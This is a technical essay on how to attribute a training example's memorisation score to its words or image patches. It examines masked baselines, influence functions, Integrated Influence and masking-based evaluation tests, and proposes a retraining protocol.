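The two-word example had no gap because its classifier had no bias term. With both words absent, every gradient was zero. Most classifiers do have biases, so let the model be sigmoid(2x₁ − x₂ + b) with b = 0. Its predictions are the same as before, but the review now also affects b, and

$$\varphi(x_1,x_2) = 0.1966 \times p(x_1,x_2) \times (x_1 + x_2 + 1)$$

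At the input (1, 1), this is 0.1966 × 0.7311 × 3 = 0.431. At the baseline (0, 0), it is 0.1966 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.098.

| | Without a bias | With a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Removal score | 0.287 | 0.431 |
| Replacement score | 0.287 | 0.333 |
| Positive word | 0.209 | 0.300 |
| Negative word | 0.078 | 0.033 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 0.098 |

About 23% of the memorisation is now attributed to neither word. The formula gives the same result, with an error ratio of 0.5/0.7311 = 0.68 and an overlap of 1/3. The word scores have also changed, because the size of the bias gradient depends on the model's error. The positive word increases that error and gains 0.091, while the negative word reduces it and loses 0.045.

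The identity Hessian probably exaggerates the gap in this example. Every training example affects the bias, so the bias should have higher curvature than a single word's weight. If the curvature is 10 for the bias and 1 for each word, the gap falls to 0.010, or 3% of a removal score of 0.302. But DistilBERT's output for a masked sequence depends on much more than a bias. The sequence passes through both trained layers, and fine-tuning normally includes no masked texts that would constrain the model's response to it. The gap in a real model therefore has to be measured.

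### What a blank text with a label teaches

Adding a small weight ε to a blank review labelled "negative" lowers b by 0.5ε. This makes "negative" more likely for every text and raises the model's confidence in that label for the full review by 0.098ε. Replacing the review with its masked version therefore removes its words from the training set but keeps its label, which affects the model's predictions even without the words.

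The two meanings of "uninformative" can conflict. A neutral baseline for a two-class prediction gives each class a probability of 0.5, so the error is 0.5 whichever label the blank text has. With ten equally likely classes, the error is 0.9 for each label. But a blank text has a loss gradient of zero only if the model gives its label a probability of 1. If b were −3 instead, the model would give "negative" a probability of 0.953 for a blank text, so the error would be 0.047 if the text were labelled "negative" and 0.953 if it were labelled "positive". The errors for the two labels always add up to 1, so the gradient can't be zero for both.

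The gap is a larger share of the removal score for some training examples than for others. If the review with both words has the label "positive", its removal score is only 0.159, but the gap is still 0.098, or 62% of that score. The positive word scores −0.103 and the negative word 0.164.

An easy review can have a negative replacement score. For example, a review that contains only the positive word and has the label "positive" has a removal score of 0.025. The gap is 0.052, so the replacement score is −0.027. Replacing this review with a blank one would raise the model's confidence in the review's label, because the model's error is 0.12 on the review and 0.5 on the blank text. The word's score would be negative although the review's memorisation score is positive.

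The reviews that Zheng and Jiang chose for attribution are less exposed to this problem. Other things being equal, the removal score is proportional to P(1 − P)², which is largest when P is 1/3. At that value the model's error is 0.67, and a neutral blank gives an error ratio of 0.75. When the model gives the label a probability of 0.95, the ratio is 10, and an overlap of only 0.1 would make the gap as large as the whole removal score. Many such cases should appear when the method is applied to an entire training set and not just to the top of the ranking.

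### A check and three possible repairs

The check takes almost no extra computation, because the vector s and the two loss gradients are already available from the completeness check. A program can print the removal score, the replacement score and their difference for each example. Checking one typical text is not enough, because the difference depends on the label and may depend on the length. Sinha Roy and Kundu's measurements showed that the output at a masked baseline does depend on length.

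It also matters whether the baseline masks the start marker, because Zheng and Jiang's classifier predicts from the final internal vector at this marker. Zheng and Jiang describe the baseline as only [MASK] tokens, but it is unclear whether they mask the marker too. If the baseline keeps the marker, the marker's score is zero, and whatever the model learns from the marker and the label alone is included in the gap.

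The following repairs come from the algebra and are untested proposals.

The simplest is to report the gap as a separate share, belonging to the label:

$$M_{\text{remove}}(z) = \varphi(X') + \sum_{t=1}^{N} a_t$$

In the example, the label gets 0.098, the positive word 0.300 and the negative word 0.033, which add up to the removal score of 0.431. The word scores do not change, and the label's score shows how much of the memorisation does not depend on any particular word.

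Another option is to change the baseline's label. If the masked text's label is the model's own set of probabilities for that text, its loss gradient is zero and the two scores agree exactly. But the label then has to change along the path as well as the words. In the example, the target probability of "positive" falls from 0.5 to 0 while both words rise from 0 to 1. The label's score is then 0.197, the positive word's is 0.251 and the negative word's is −0.016. The total is still 0.431, but the label's share has doubled and the negative word's score has changed sign. If the label changes before the words, the result is the same as in the first repair. That order is easier to interpret because all the words are compared under the review's actual label.

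One could also adjust the masked embeddings until φ(X′) is zero. However, the adjusted embeddings might reach zero through hidden content that cancels the label's effect, and the token scores would then include the effect of that content. This would be the same fault as in the adversarial microscope photograph that scores zero for "elephant".

### The baseline that influence functions imply

Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) prove in *Integrated Influence* that the removal score has an implicit baseline, even though it only takes weight away from an example. An influence function gives the same result as a single-step comparison with a dataset that keeps each text but changes its label to one that produces no gradient. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, this label is the model's own prediction.

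This explains why the two memorisation scores differ. The removal score compares the review with the same text under a label the model already predicts, while the replacement score compares it with a blank text under its original label. A better mask token alone would therefore not make the scores equal.

It also means that an example the model fits perfectly has no influence on anything. Yang and colleagues give the example of a regression curve that passes exactly through a training point. Removing that point leaves the curve unchanged because the neighbouring points give the same curve, even though a nearby test point seems to depend on all of them. They count this as a failure of methods that remove one example at a time. For memorisation, however, zero influence is the right result, since Feldman's score is meant to be low when other examples supply the same information. A perfect fit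 is a more serious problem in deep networks, where retraining can end at a different minimum.

Their alternative, Integrated Influence, applies the idea of a path to the whole training set. Each label moves in a straight line from a baseline value ȳᵢ to its true value yᵢ, and the model's parameters change with the labels. The contribution of example i to the test loss is

$$I(i) = -\int_0^1 G(t)\,H(t)^{-1} J_i(t)\,(y_i - \bar y_i)\,dt$$

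G(t) is the gradient of the test loss at stage t, H(t) is the Hessian, and Jᵢ(t) describes how the example's loss gradient changes with its label. The contributions add up to the final model's test loss minus the baseline model's. Zheng and Jiang's formula keeps s fixed along the path, but here the corresponding product of G and H⁻¹ changes at every stage.

Yang and colleagues obtain the baseline labels by unlearning. They train the model for a few passes to raise the loss on the test example, while a second term keeps the training loss low, and use the changed model's predictions for the training inputs as the baseline labels. They reject constant or shuffled labels, which would make the baseline uninformative but are so far from the real labels that the path would be long and the approximation poor. To follow the path, the method updates the model briefly at each of a few stages instead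 of retraining it in full.

The table compares the method with influence functions, TracIn and TRAK. TracIn multiplies the gradients of training and test examples at several points during training, and TRAK approximates influence after compressing the gradients with random projections. The first four rows give the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses for models trained on 5,000 random subsets of the data. The last two rows show how well self-influence separates mislabelled examples from correct ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

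| Test | Integrated Influence | Influence function | TracIn | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, little noise in the training data | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.815 | not tested |
| Linear regression, noisy training and test data | 0.744 | 0.634 | 0.607 | not tested |
| Linear regression, noisy training data only | 0.768 | 0.423 | 0.405 | not tested |
| Handwritten digits | 0.164 | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.112 |
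| Mislabelled digits | 0.885 | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.866 |
| Mislabelled CIFAR-10 images | 0.736 | out of memory | 0.677 | 0.728 |

The advantage is large for regression with noisy training data, but every correlation is low for the digit classifier. The margins are small in the two tests of self-influence, which matter most for memorisation. Each test used 1,000 training images with 100 wrong labels, so the sampling error of a single result for the digits is about 0.02, more than the lead of 0.016 over influence functions. The error of the difference may be smaller because the methods were tested on the same images. The experiments also changed the baseline and the path together, so the gains cannot be attributed to the baseline alone.

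The self-influence tests used a different baseline from the others. Unlearning one test example makes no sense when every training example is also a test example, so Yang and colleagues took one step up the loss gradient for each example and used the changed model's prediction as that example's baseline label. Choi and colleagues started with the same step but changed the image instead of the label.

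For classification, Yang and colleagues keep only the true class's entry in each intermediate label to avoid very large gradients. A label of 0.9 for the true class and 0.1 for another becomes 0.9 and 0. Its loss is −0.9 log p, which is the loss of the original example at 90% weight, so moving along the path resembles changing the example's weight. The method then integrates influence over a range of weights, whereas the removal score uses only the slope at full weight. Integrating could reduce the error from relying on that slope, but if the model gives the true class a probability of 0.95, the range would start near 0.95 and leave out all the lower weights.

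Integrated Influence does not replace the masked baseline because it gives one number per training example. Its path changes the labels but not the text, so dividing that number among tokens would still require a second path through the text.

### What stands in for [MASK] in images

Zheng and Jiang also attributed memorisation to patches of CIFAR-10 images, which have no mask token. Neither their paper nor the README in their code repository specifies the image baseline; the README only lists the script that computes the scores and attributions. The patch maps depend on the baseline, so anyone reproducing them first needs to find it in that script.

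Their set-up allows at least two baselines: a blank image passed through the frozen ResNet50, or a grid of zeros given directly to the small trained network in place of ResNet50's features. These differ because ResNet50 has bias terms and can produce non-zero features for a black image. With a grid of zeros, the gradient for the small network's first-layer weights is zero, but its biases still learn from the label, so the gap remains.

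*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) considers three neutral values for masking individual pixels: the dataset average, a random number, and a blurred value from the surrounding pixels. The average has the same weakness as any constant colour. The random numbers are less neutral than they appear, because they range from 0 to 1 while the images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so every replacement is at or above the average.

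For memorisation, it also matters what the model would learn from such an image with the original label. A grey square labelled "cat" has an error of about 0.9 if the model assigns equal probability to all ten classes. Averaging over random training images is one of the better choices for explaining a prediction, but for memorisation it could be worse than the grey square. Most of the images drawn would show something other than a cat, so the baseline would consist largely of mislabelled examples, which tend to have a strong influence.

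Drawing baselines only from images of the same class that the model already classifies with confidence would avoid this. Their labels are correct and their loss gradients are close to zero, so the gap should be small. The attribution would then show what the model had to memorise about this cat beyond what it has learned about typical cats. This proposal is also untested, and features shared by the image and the baseline would still get no credit.

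Bacha and George take the gradient of an influence score with respect to the training image, average it over 50 noisy copies, and use the result as a map. This method needs no baseline image, but the values in the map do not add up to the influence, and they describe only the effect of small changes to the image.

Their influence score would also make a masked baseline harder to find, because it depends on the angle between two gradients and not on their lengths. A blank image with a tiny loss gradient could therefore score as high as one with a large gradient, and the score is undefined if the gradient is exactly zero.

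A blank input does have no influence in one case that Bacha and George work out by hand. They fit a linear regression with two features, no intercept, and a penalty λ on large weights. One training point is (0, c), and all the others have a second feature of zero. For a test point (0, t), the prediction is tc²/(c² + λ), and all of it comes from the second feature of that one training point. With c = 2, t = 1 and λ = 1, the prediction is 0.8. A training point at (0, 0) would contribute nothing, whatever its label, because both of its gradients are zero. Adding an intercept would let it contribute, as adding a bias does in the two-word classifier.

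### Models trained without a mask token

For a classifier built on a next-token model, the usual substitutes for [MASK] are zero vectors and padding embeddings. Both are doubtful baselines for explaining a prediction, but a user can still compare them as baselines for memorisation by computing φ(X′) for each one under every label and preferring the one with the smallest gaps between labels. If the baseline uses padding embeddings, the model must still attend to every position. Software normally makes the model ignore padded positions, in which case the embeddings there would not affect the output and their gradients would be zero.

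The retained label causes more difficulty when the model learns to predict the text itself, because each token is then both part of the input and a target. Masking the input leaves the targets in place, so the baseline example trains the model to produce the original words without any context. If a name makes up one token in 10,000 and the model predicts it from this frequency alone, the loss on it is −log 0.0001 = 9.2, compared with 0.69 for a neutral blank in a two-class task. Much of the memorisation of a rare name may therefore be learning that the name occurs at all, and this part would be in the gap.

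Training with masks solves only the first of these problems. The diffusion model Steerling-8B is trained with masks, but its training examples include fully masked passages with their original words as targets, so such a passage is meant to have an influence. At best, the influences of many such passages cancel out on average. Similarly, a classifier fine-tuned on blank texts with labels drawn at their usual frequencies would learn those frequencies, but a blank text with any one label would still have a loss gradient.

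For a long passage, the masked baseline may be an unusual input even for Steerling-8B. Its training divides each text into blocks and draws a separate noise level for each, so long passages are rarely masked throughout. If a block had 16 tokens, one block in 17 would be fully masked on average, but two neighbouring blocks would both be fully masked only once in 289 times. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* treats the inverse Hessian needed to measure training influence as intractable at this scale. It retrieves similar training passages instead, without claiming that they caused the output.

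## Testing the token scores and reading the results

Completeness means that the token scores add up to the replacement score, but not that the highest-scored tokens are the ones the model had to memorise. To test whether they are, Zheng and Jiang masked the highest-scored tokens in a training example and measured how much of the example's self-influence disappeared.

### The reduction rate

Take a memorised example with embeddings X. A program replaces the k% of its tokens that have the highest scores with [MASK] and keeps the label. It then computes how strongly this masked copy, with embeddings Xₖ, influences the model's confidence in the original example. The reduction rate is the share of self-influence lost, averaged over a set Z of examples:

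$$\text{reduction rate} = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} \frac{\varphi(X) - \varphi(X_k)}{\varphi(X)}$$

The token scores split up this same function φ, and φ(X) is the removal score. Measuring influence on the loss instead of the probability would multiply both values of φ by 1/P, so the rate would stay the same.

The two-word classifier with a bias shows how the rate behaves. Its training review is labelled "negative" but contains both a positive and a negative word.

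| Masked in the training copy | Model's error on the copy | φ | Reduction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 | 0.431 | 0% |
| Positive word | 0.27 | 0.106 | 75% |
| Negative word | 0.88 | 0.346 | 20% |
| Both words | 0.50 | 0.098 | 77% |

The positive word scores 0.300 and the negative word 0.033. Masking by score therefore starts with the positive word and reaches 75% after one step. Masking one of the two words at random reaches 48% on average.

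To save computation, Zheng and Jiang ran the test only on the 10% of examples with the highest memorisation scores, which is 692 reviews in SST-2. Masking the highest-scored tokens reduced self-influence far more than masking the same number of random tokens, until almost 90% of the tokens were masked. The difference must disappear at 100%, because both procedures have then masked every token.

The rate would not work in this form on a whole training set, because the formula divides by the memorisation score, which is zero for many examples.

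### The end of the curve

At 100% masking, Xₖ is the baseline X′. For a single example, the rate is then

$$\frac{\varphi(X) - \varphi(X')}{\varphi(X)} = \frac{M_{\text{replace}}}{M_{\text{remove}}}$$

The right-hand end of the curve therefore measures the baseline's influence. In the two-word example it is 77%, and the missing 23% comes from the blank text with its retained label. Zheng and Jiang assume that their baseline has no influence, so their curves should end at 100%, but they don't discuss where the curves end. A curve can also end above 100%, which would mean that extra weight on the blank text lowers the model's confidence in the label. Values above and below 100% can cancel in the average, so it is better to look at the end value for each example.

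The curve can also fall as more words are masked. If the label of the two-word review is "positive", the negative word has the higher score, and masking it gives a rate of 70%. Masking the positive word as well lowers the rate to 38%, because that word had a negative score and the blank text is harder to classify as "positive" than the positive word alone. A comparison at one masking level could miss this fall, so the whole curve matters.

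### What the masking test leaves open

Zheng and Jiang used the same influence function to compute the token scores and to evaluate them. If random numbers replaced the vector s, which contains the inverse Hessian, φ would not measure memorisation. But the integral would still divide φ among the tokens, and masking the highest-scored ones would still tend to reduce φ faster than masking random ones. A high reduction rate is therefore evidence that the integral divides φ sensibly, but not that φ predicts what happens when the training data change.

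The test also uses [MASK] both as the baseline for the scores and as the replacement for the tokens. This may favour the method, and random masking doesn't control for it, only for the number of masks.

Finally, nobody retrained a model on the masked examples. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much retraining can matter when explaining predictions. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant. The accuracy of a classifier trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore happened because the altered images were unlike the training data, not because information was lost.

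A bad ranking can even look good if the model isn't retrained. Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly when they kept the original model. When they retrained it after each removal, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

Fine-tuning a model on randomly masked texts partly solves the problem that masked texts differ from its training data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses this method so that a masking test needs no retraining at each step. For memorisation, it would make the gradients of masked reviews more reliable, but the scores would still be tested with the same influence function that produced them.

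Random masking was also the only comparison. Zheng and Jiang's published code lists evaluation scripts for memorisation attributions and random attributions, but none for simpler gradient methods. The test therefore doesn't show that the integral was necessary. In the two-word example without a bias, multiplying one gradient by the input also puts the positive word first, so it would produce the same curve as Integrated Gradients.

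Evidence from predictions suggests that either Integrated Gradients or the length of the gradient could do better in such a comparison. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) masked the highest-scored tokens throughout a dataset in steps of 10%, retraining the model after each step. They scored each method by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, as a percentage of the largest possible area. For RoBERTa on film reviews, Integrated Gradients scored 32.9% and the length of the gradient 26.1%. On a synthetic reasoning task, they scored −27.9% and 34.0% respectively, although the first figure has a very wide margin of error. The researchers used a zero baseline for Integrated Gradients, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

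### What the highest scores fell on

Zheng and Jiang showed token scores for the three most memorised reviews in each of SST-2's two classes, and for the most memorised example in each of the ten classes in Yahoo! Answers and in CIFAR-10.

| Training example | Label | Parts with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Review that starts with praise and then complains about clichés | Negative | "tremendous promise", "intriguing and alluring" |
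| Question about taking over a business in women's health | Health | "business" |
| Question about a son who plays two school sports and needs better grades | Education & Reference | "sports" |
| Question about the origin of the term "gridiron" | Sports | "football", "field" |
| Picture of a cat that looks like a frog | Cat | Patches around the belly |
| Picture of a dog that looks like a horse | Dog | Patches on the body |

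In the dog picture, the patches on the head had negative scores. The head is typical of dogs, so the model can learn it from the rest of the training set. Zheng and Jiang conclude that, in SST-2 and CIFAR-10, the model tends to memorise the parts of an example that are negatively correlated with its label.

"Football" and "field" don't fit this pattern, since both words suit the label "Sports". Zheng and Jiang tentatively suggest that the phrase "football field" is atypical, because it occurs in only two of 1,000 Sports examples. But most two-word phrases in a long question are probably as rare, so rarity alone doesn't explain why this one scored higher than the others. A better check would be to add a few Sports questions containing "football field" to the training set and see whether the score falls.

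They left out the entailment task because they found its scores hard to interpret. The difficulty may come from memorised pairs such as "keyboard" and "piano", because Integrated Gradients gives each token one number and cannot show that two tokens matter only together. Bastings and colleagues similarly limited their planted shortcuts to particular words, because a reader can hardly recognise a grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

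In the image experiments, Zheng and Jiang trained their network on features from a frozen ResNet50, so the scores apply to cells of the feature grid rather than to the pixels they describe as memorised. Each cell in a deep layer draws on a much larger area of the image than the patch that represents it in the figure, so a high score on the cat's belly locates the memorised content only roughly.

### Why words that contradict the label score high

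The two-word example uses a logistic regression model. In Koh and Liang's formula for this type of model, a training example's influence is proportional to the model's error on it. Masking the positive word cuts that error from 0.73 to 0.27, while masking the negative word instead raises it to 0.88. The positive word gets most of the score because it contradicts the label "negative".

The pattern that Zheng and Jiang found thus follows partly from how they define memorisation. This doesn't make it wrong, since the phrase "tremendous promise" would push a model that had never seen the review towards "positive", and the model has to learn the "negative" label from the review itself. But the pattern is weaker evidence than it would be if the definition didn't itself tend to give such words higher scores.

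Ordinary Integrated Gradients, applied to the probability of the correct label, is a simpler method to compare against. It gives negative scores to words that count against the label. If these are nearly always the words with the highest memorisation scores, the extra computation needed for those scores adds little. Otherwise, the differences should appear mostly among rare words, because the inverse Hessian raises the score of a word that few other examples constrain. Such a word can score high even when it agrees with the label, which is one possible explanation for "football field".

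The displayed examples are not enough to establish how general the pattern is. Zheng and Jiang chose them by memorisation rank, which avoids the bias of hand-picking but favours examples containing evidence against their own label, because such evidence helps raise the memorisation score. The six displayed reviews are fewer than 1% of the 692 in the masking test, and Zheng and Jiang judged the correlation with the label by reading them.

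One could use SST-2's sentiment labels for phrases to calculate, for all 692 reviews, how often the highest-scored phrase has the opposite sentiment to the review. The right comparison is the share of opposite-sentiment phrases among all phrases in the same reviews, since these reviews contain an unusual number of them. Repeating the calculation for reviews from the middle of the memorisation ranking would show whether the pattern extends beyond the most memorised reviews.

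### A unique feature planted in one image

A planted feature gives the researcher more control, because nothing else in the training set can teach the model about it. In *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks*, Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) drew a letter "A", 5 by 5 pixels, in the corner of a single training image. After training, they added the letter to images from a different dataset and measured how much the model's output changed. They subtracted the average change caused by random patches of the same size. A positive difference meant the model had memorised the letter.

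The first test used MNIST's handwritten digits. None of the 15 networks trained without the letter had a positive difference, but eight of the 15 trained with it did.

They then tested whether a model is more likely to memorise the letter if it appears on an image with high self-influence. They measured self-influence with TracIn at ten points during training, then trained a separate network for each of the 15 highest-scoring and 15 lowest-scoring images. On MNIST, the correlation between self-influence and memorisation of the letter was 0.43. They found no strong correlation on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) or CIFAR-10, where networks often memorised the letter even on images with low self-influence.

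With 30 images, the true value behind a measured correlation of 0.43 could plausibly lie anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. Taking images only from the two ends of the ranking also tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would. Hartley and Tsaftaris suggest that on the harder datasets, the label may be easier to fit from the letter than from the picture itself, and that TracIn may not identify the memorable examples in more complex data.

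This study shows that the score for a whole example can be a poor guide to whether the model has memorised a particular feature in it. Searching only the top 10% of examples by score could therefore miss many memorised features. The study doesn't test memorisation attribution directly, because it used a score without a Hessian and did not divide that score among patches to see whether the letter received the largest share.

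Chance also plays a large part. In a follow-up, *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) trained networks repeatedly with different random seeds. They counted a feature as memorised if adding it to images significantly raised the probability of its training label.

| Dataset | Training runs | Networks that memorised the feature |
|---|---|---|
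| Two moons (artificial points) | 1,000 | 65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 46% |
| CelebA (faces) | 10 | 80% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 10 | 60% |

These shares may be too high. With many test images, even a tiny rise in probability is statistically significant, and the average rise was only 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.007 on CheXpert. Some networks might also respond this way to the feature without having seen it in training. Still, the variation between seeds means that a test on one trained model can't show whether an attribution method has found or missed a memorised feature.

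### A protocol for a stronger test

A stronger test would compare the token scores with the effect of retraining. For a set of tokens T in a training example z, the quantity to measure is

$$\Delta_T(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{seeds}}\big[P(y|x;\text{ trained on } z) - P(y|x;\text{ trained on } z \text{ with } T \text{ masked})\big]$$

As in the influence calculation, only the training copy changes. The following steps adapt existing designs to memorisation, and nobody has yet run them in this combination.

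1. **Choose the examples before computing any token scores.** Take, for instance, 25 reviews from the most memorised 10% and 25 at random from the rest.
2. **Plant tokens in some of them.** In one group, insert a word that occurs nowhere else in the training set. In another, insert two words that each occur elsewhere under both labels but occur together only here. This pair tests the case that made the entailment scores hard to interpret. Bastings and colleagues added their shortcuts to many examples, so their models could learn them as a general rule, whereas a test of memorisation needs tokens that occur once.
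3. **Check which plants the models memorised.** Insert the tokens into unseen reviews and compare the outputs of models trained with and without them. A method should not lose marks for missing a word that the model ignored.
4. **Rank the tokens with several methods.** Besides the memorisation scores, use random tokens, the length of the gradient, and ordinary Integrated Gradients on the prediction. Hooker and colleagues also included an edge detector, which ignores the model entirely. For text, the rarest words in the review could serve the same purpose.
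5. **Retrain with the chosen tokens masked.** Mask the same number of tokens for each method and estimate Δ over many seeds.
6. **Change the replacement.** Repeat the test with the tokens deleted or replaced by the unknown-word token, so that a method gains nothing from using [MASK] as its baseline.
7. **Recompute the scores after each round of masking.** Masking "tremendous promise" leaves "intriguing and alluring" in place, and the model may learn the same exception from that phrase.

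The natural measures for planted tokens are precision and the average depth in the ranking at which all the planted tokens have appeared. Bastings and colleagues found that a method with a precision of 0.56 had an average depth of 13 tokens, while one with a precision of 0.60 had an average depth of 21, because it often ranked one planted token at the top and the other far down.

The planted tokens and Δ can give different results. A model may memorise a planted word but learn the label from other words when that word is masked, so Δ is close to zero. Both are therefore worth reporting.

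Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, recommend the reverse procedure, which keeps the highest-scored features and removes the rest. They point out that the usual test leaves in features with negative scores, which can still reveal the class. They also warn that using a replacement other than the method's baseline can bias the evaluation. This is one reason to report the results of step 6 separately for each replacement.

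Masking many reviews at once creates another problem. Madsen and colleagues note that masks chosen with the help of the label can leak the label. If a program masks the praise in every highly memorised negative review, the remaining praise becomes a more reliable sign of a positive review. Masking only a few reviews in each training run keeps this effect small.

The number of seeds affects the compute required more than anything else. Zheng and Jiang got nearly the same ranking of examples from three seeds, but *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions select noticeably different examples when the order of the training data changes. The true effect of removing an example also varies between training runs, and *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that this variation was often larger than the average effect. In *Distributional Training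 Data Attribution* (2025), predicted and actual average effects for a small network reached a correlation of nearly 90%, but only with hundreds of seeds. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that changing one example at a time can miss effects that appear only when a group changes together.

Pairing the runs reduces the noise. For each of 50 seeds, *LoRIF* (2026) trained a small language model once on all its data and once without each of 50 examples, for 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed had the same starting values and data order. If paired differences in confidence had a standard deviation of 0.10, 50 seeds would give a standard error of 0.014, small enough to detect an average effect of 0.05.

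With 50 reviews, five sets of tokens for each and 50 seeds, the basic test would take 12,550 runs, or about nine days on one graphics card at a minute per run. If each run instead assigned every review at random to one of its five sets or to no masking, about 300 runs would give the same number of measurements. The measurements would be noisier, and with all 50 reviews changing at once, the masks could again leak some information about the labels.

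## Other ways to locate what was memorised in an input

Testing what a model memorised by retraining it takes thousands of training runs, but other methods need only one trained model. Some score the parts of a training example by their influence, as memorisation attribution does. Others take memorisation to mean recitation, and look for the words in a prompt that make a model repeat its training data.

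### The gradient of influence

The simplest method comes from Koh and Liang, who derived it from their formula for replacing one training example with another. If the new input differs from the old one only by a small change δ, the difference between the two loss gradients is approximately a second derivative multiplied by δ. Per unit of weight, the loss on a test example then changes by

$$-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta$$

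The expression multiplying δ is a list with one value for each number in the training input. Koh and Liang noted that this list can help identify the training features most responsible for a prediction, but they used it for attacks in which barely visible changes to training images flip a model's predictions on test images.

If the test example is the training example itself and the model's confidence replaces the loss, the list is the gradient of φ at the input, up to a sign. Memorisation attribution averages the gradient of φ over 50 points between the baseline and the input. The single gradient needs no baseline and only one double-backward pass instead of 50, but its values don't add up to the influence.

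Both methods need the vector s, and computing it usually takes most of the running time, so using the single gradient saves little time. Doubt about whether the baseline is suitable is a better reason to choose it.

### Plain gradients against Integrated Gradients

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, compared feature attribution and instance attribution as ways to find artefacts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training set but have little to do with the task. For example, some IMDB film reviews contain a rating such as "8/10". They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that contained ratings. Replacing each rating r with 10 − r flipped 34% of the predictions, which shows that the model relied on the ratings.

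For each test review, they took the most and least influential 10% of the training reviews, picked the highest-scoring token in each, and listed the five tokens that came up most often. The method succeeded if the list included a number from 1 to 10. They measured influence in two ways. Relative influence divides the usual influence by the size of the parameter change that the training review would cause. Euclidean similarity uses the distance between the test and training reviews.

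A second task used pairs of sentences in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. Models often take this overlap as a sign that the second sentence follows from the first. A method succeeded if the token it ranked highest in the training example occurred in both sentences. Choosing a token at random succeeds 16.7% of the time.

| How tokens were scored | Ratings, relative influence | Ratings, Euclidean similarity | Overlap, relative influence | Overlap, Euclidean similarity |
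|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 98% | 84% | 37.9% | 71.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 78% | 53% | 39.5% | 80.9% |
| Word-count classifier | 48% | 99% | not tested | not tested |

Plain gradients clearly did better on the ratings, and Integrated Gradients did better on the overlap. The best result for ratings came from a method that uses no input gradients, a logistic regression that learns which words separate influential reviews from uninfluential ones. But the same classifier found only 48% with the other influence measure. Which two measures are paired seems to matter at least as much as integrating the gradients.

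The ratings test also provides little evidence about memorisation, because it rewards finding a token that recurs across about 1,000 training reviews, whereas a memorised detail may occur in only one. Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't specify a baseline for Integrated Gradients, and a poor one could account for part of the gap. Their results are still a good reason to include the plain gradient in any test of memorisation attribution.

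They reduced each token's gradient to one number by averaging it over the embedding dimensions. In BERT, this average is exactly zero before the model's first normalisation layer, because that layer subtracts the mean across dimensions, so adding the same amount to every dimension beforehand has no effect. Taking the gradient after that layer avoids this.

A small user study suggests that highlighting words in training examples helps people find artefacts in the data. Nine graduate students looked for artefacts that the researchers had inserted into reviews, such as particular first names. They found 3.7% of the artefacts when shown influential training reviews without highlights, 31.6% when shown Integrated Gradients on the misclassified review, and 47.0% when shown influential training reviews with gradient highlights. The last method also took longest, about ten minutes compared with eight.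 With nine participants, the gap between 31.6% and 47.0% is uncertain, but training reviews without highlights clearly helped least.

### Splitting the influence by position

For language models, there is a way to divide influence that needs neither a baseline nor a path. The loss on a text is a sum with one term for each predicted token, and the gradient for a weight matrix is also a sum over positions in the text. Let aₜ be the input to a layer at position t, and gₜ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for tracing outputs to training data, computes the share of position t as

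$$s_t = g_t^\top R\, a_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t = \text{influence of the whole text}$$

R is the gradient for the output under study, with a curvature adjustment if the method uses one. Suppose a layer has a single weight and R is 1.5. If the layer's inputs at three positions are 2, 1 and 3 and the gradients are 0.1, −0.4 and 0.2, multiplying each input by its gradient and by R gives shares of 0.3, −0.6 and 0.9. They add up to 0.6, which is 1.5 times the full gradient of 0.4. Adding the shares over all layers gives one number per position.

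An ordinary backward pass already computes aₜ and gₜ, so the split adds almost no computation. The total is the influence of the text itself, not its difference from a masked version. Applied to self-influence, the split would therefore divide the whole removal score, with no part assigned to a blank text. *dattri-LLM* demonstrates the split on Pythia-410M, a small language model, for plain gradient products and two curvature approximations, but warns that other methods in the library may not split this way.

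A position's share can differ greatly from the effect of the word there, because attention has already mixed earlier words into aₜ, and gₜ depends on the losses for later words. If a model gathers the content of a clause at a comma, the comma can get a large share even though deleting it would change little. The highlights also fall one token early. If a passage is influential because it teaches the model to predict "Paris" after "the capital of France is", the highlighted word is "is". Researchers who used this split on models with up to 52 billion parameters also found the signs of individual positions hard to interpret.

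These researchers also tried erasing one token at a time, treating its roles as input and target separately. Erasing a target is straightforward because its term can be dropped from the loss. They found no satisfying definition of erasing an input, so they used a zero vector, which brought back the baseline problem.

The split works less well for Zheng and Jiang's classifier, which predicts from the final vector at the start marker. In the feed-forward part of the last layer, gₜ is zero at every other position, so this part of the score goes entirely to the marker. Integrated Gradients computes attributions at the word embeddings, so it can assign scores to the words themselves.

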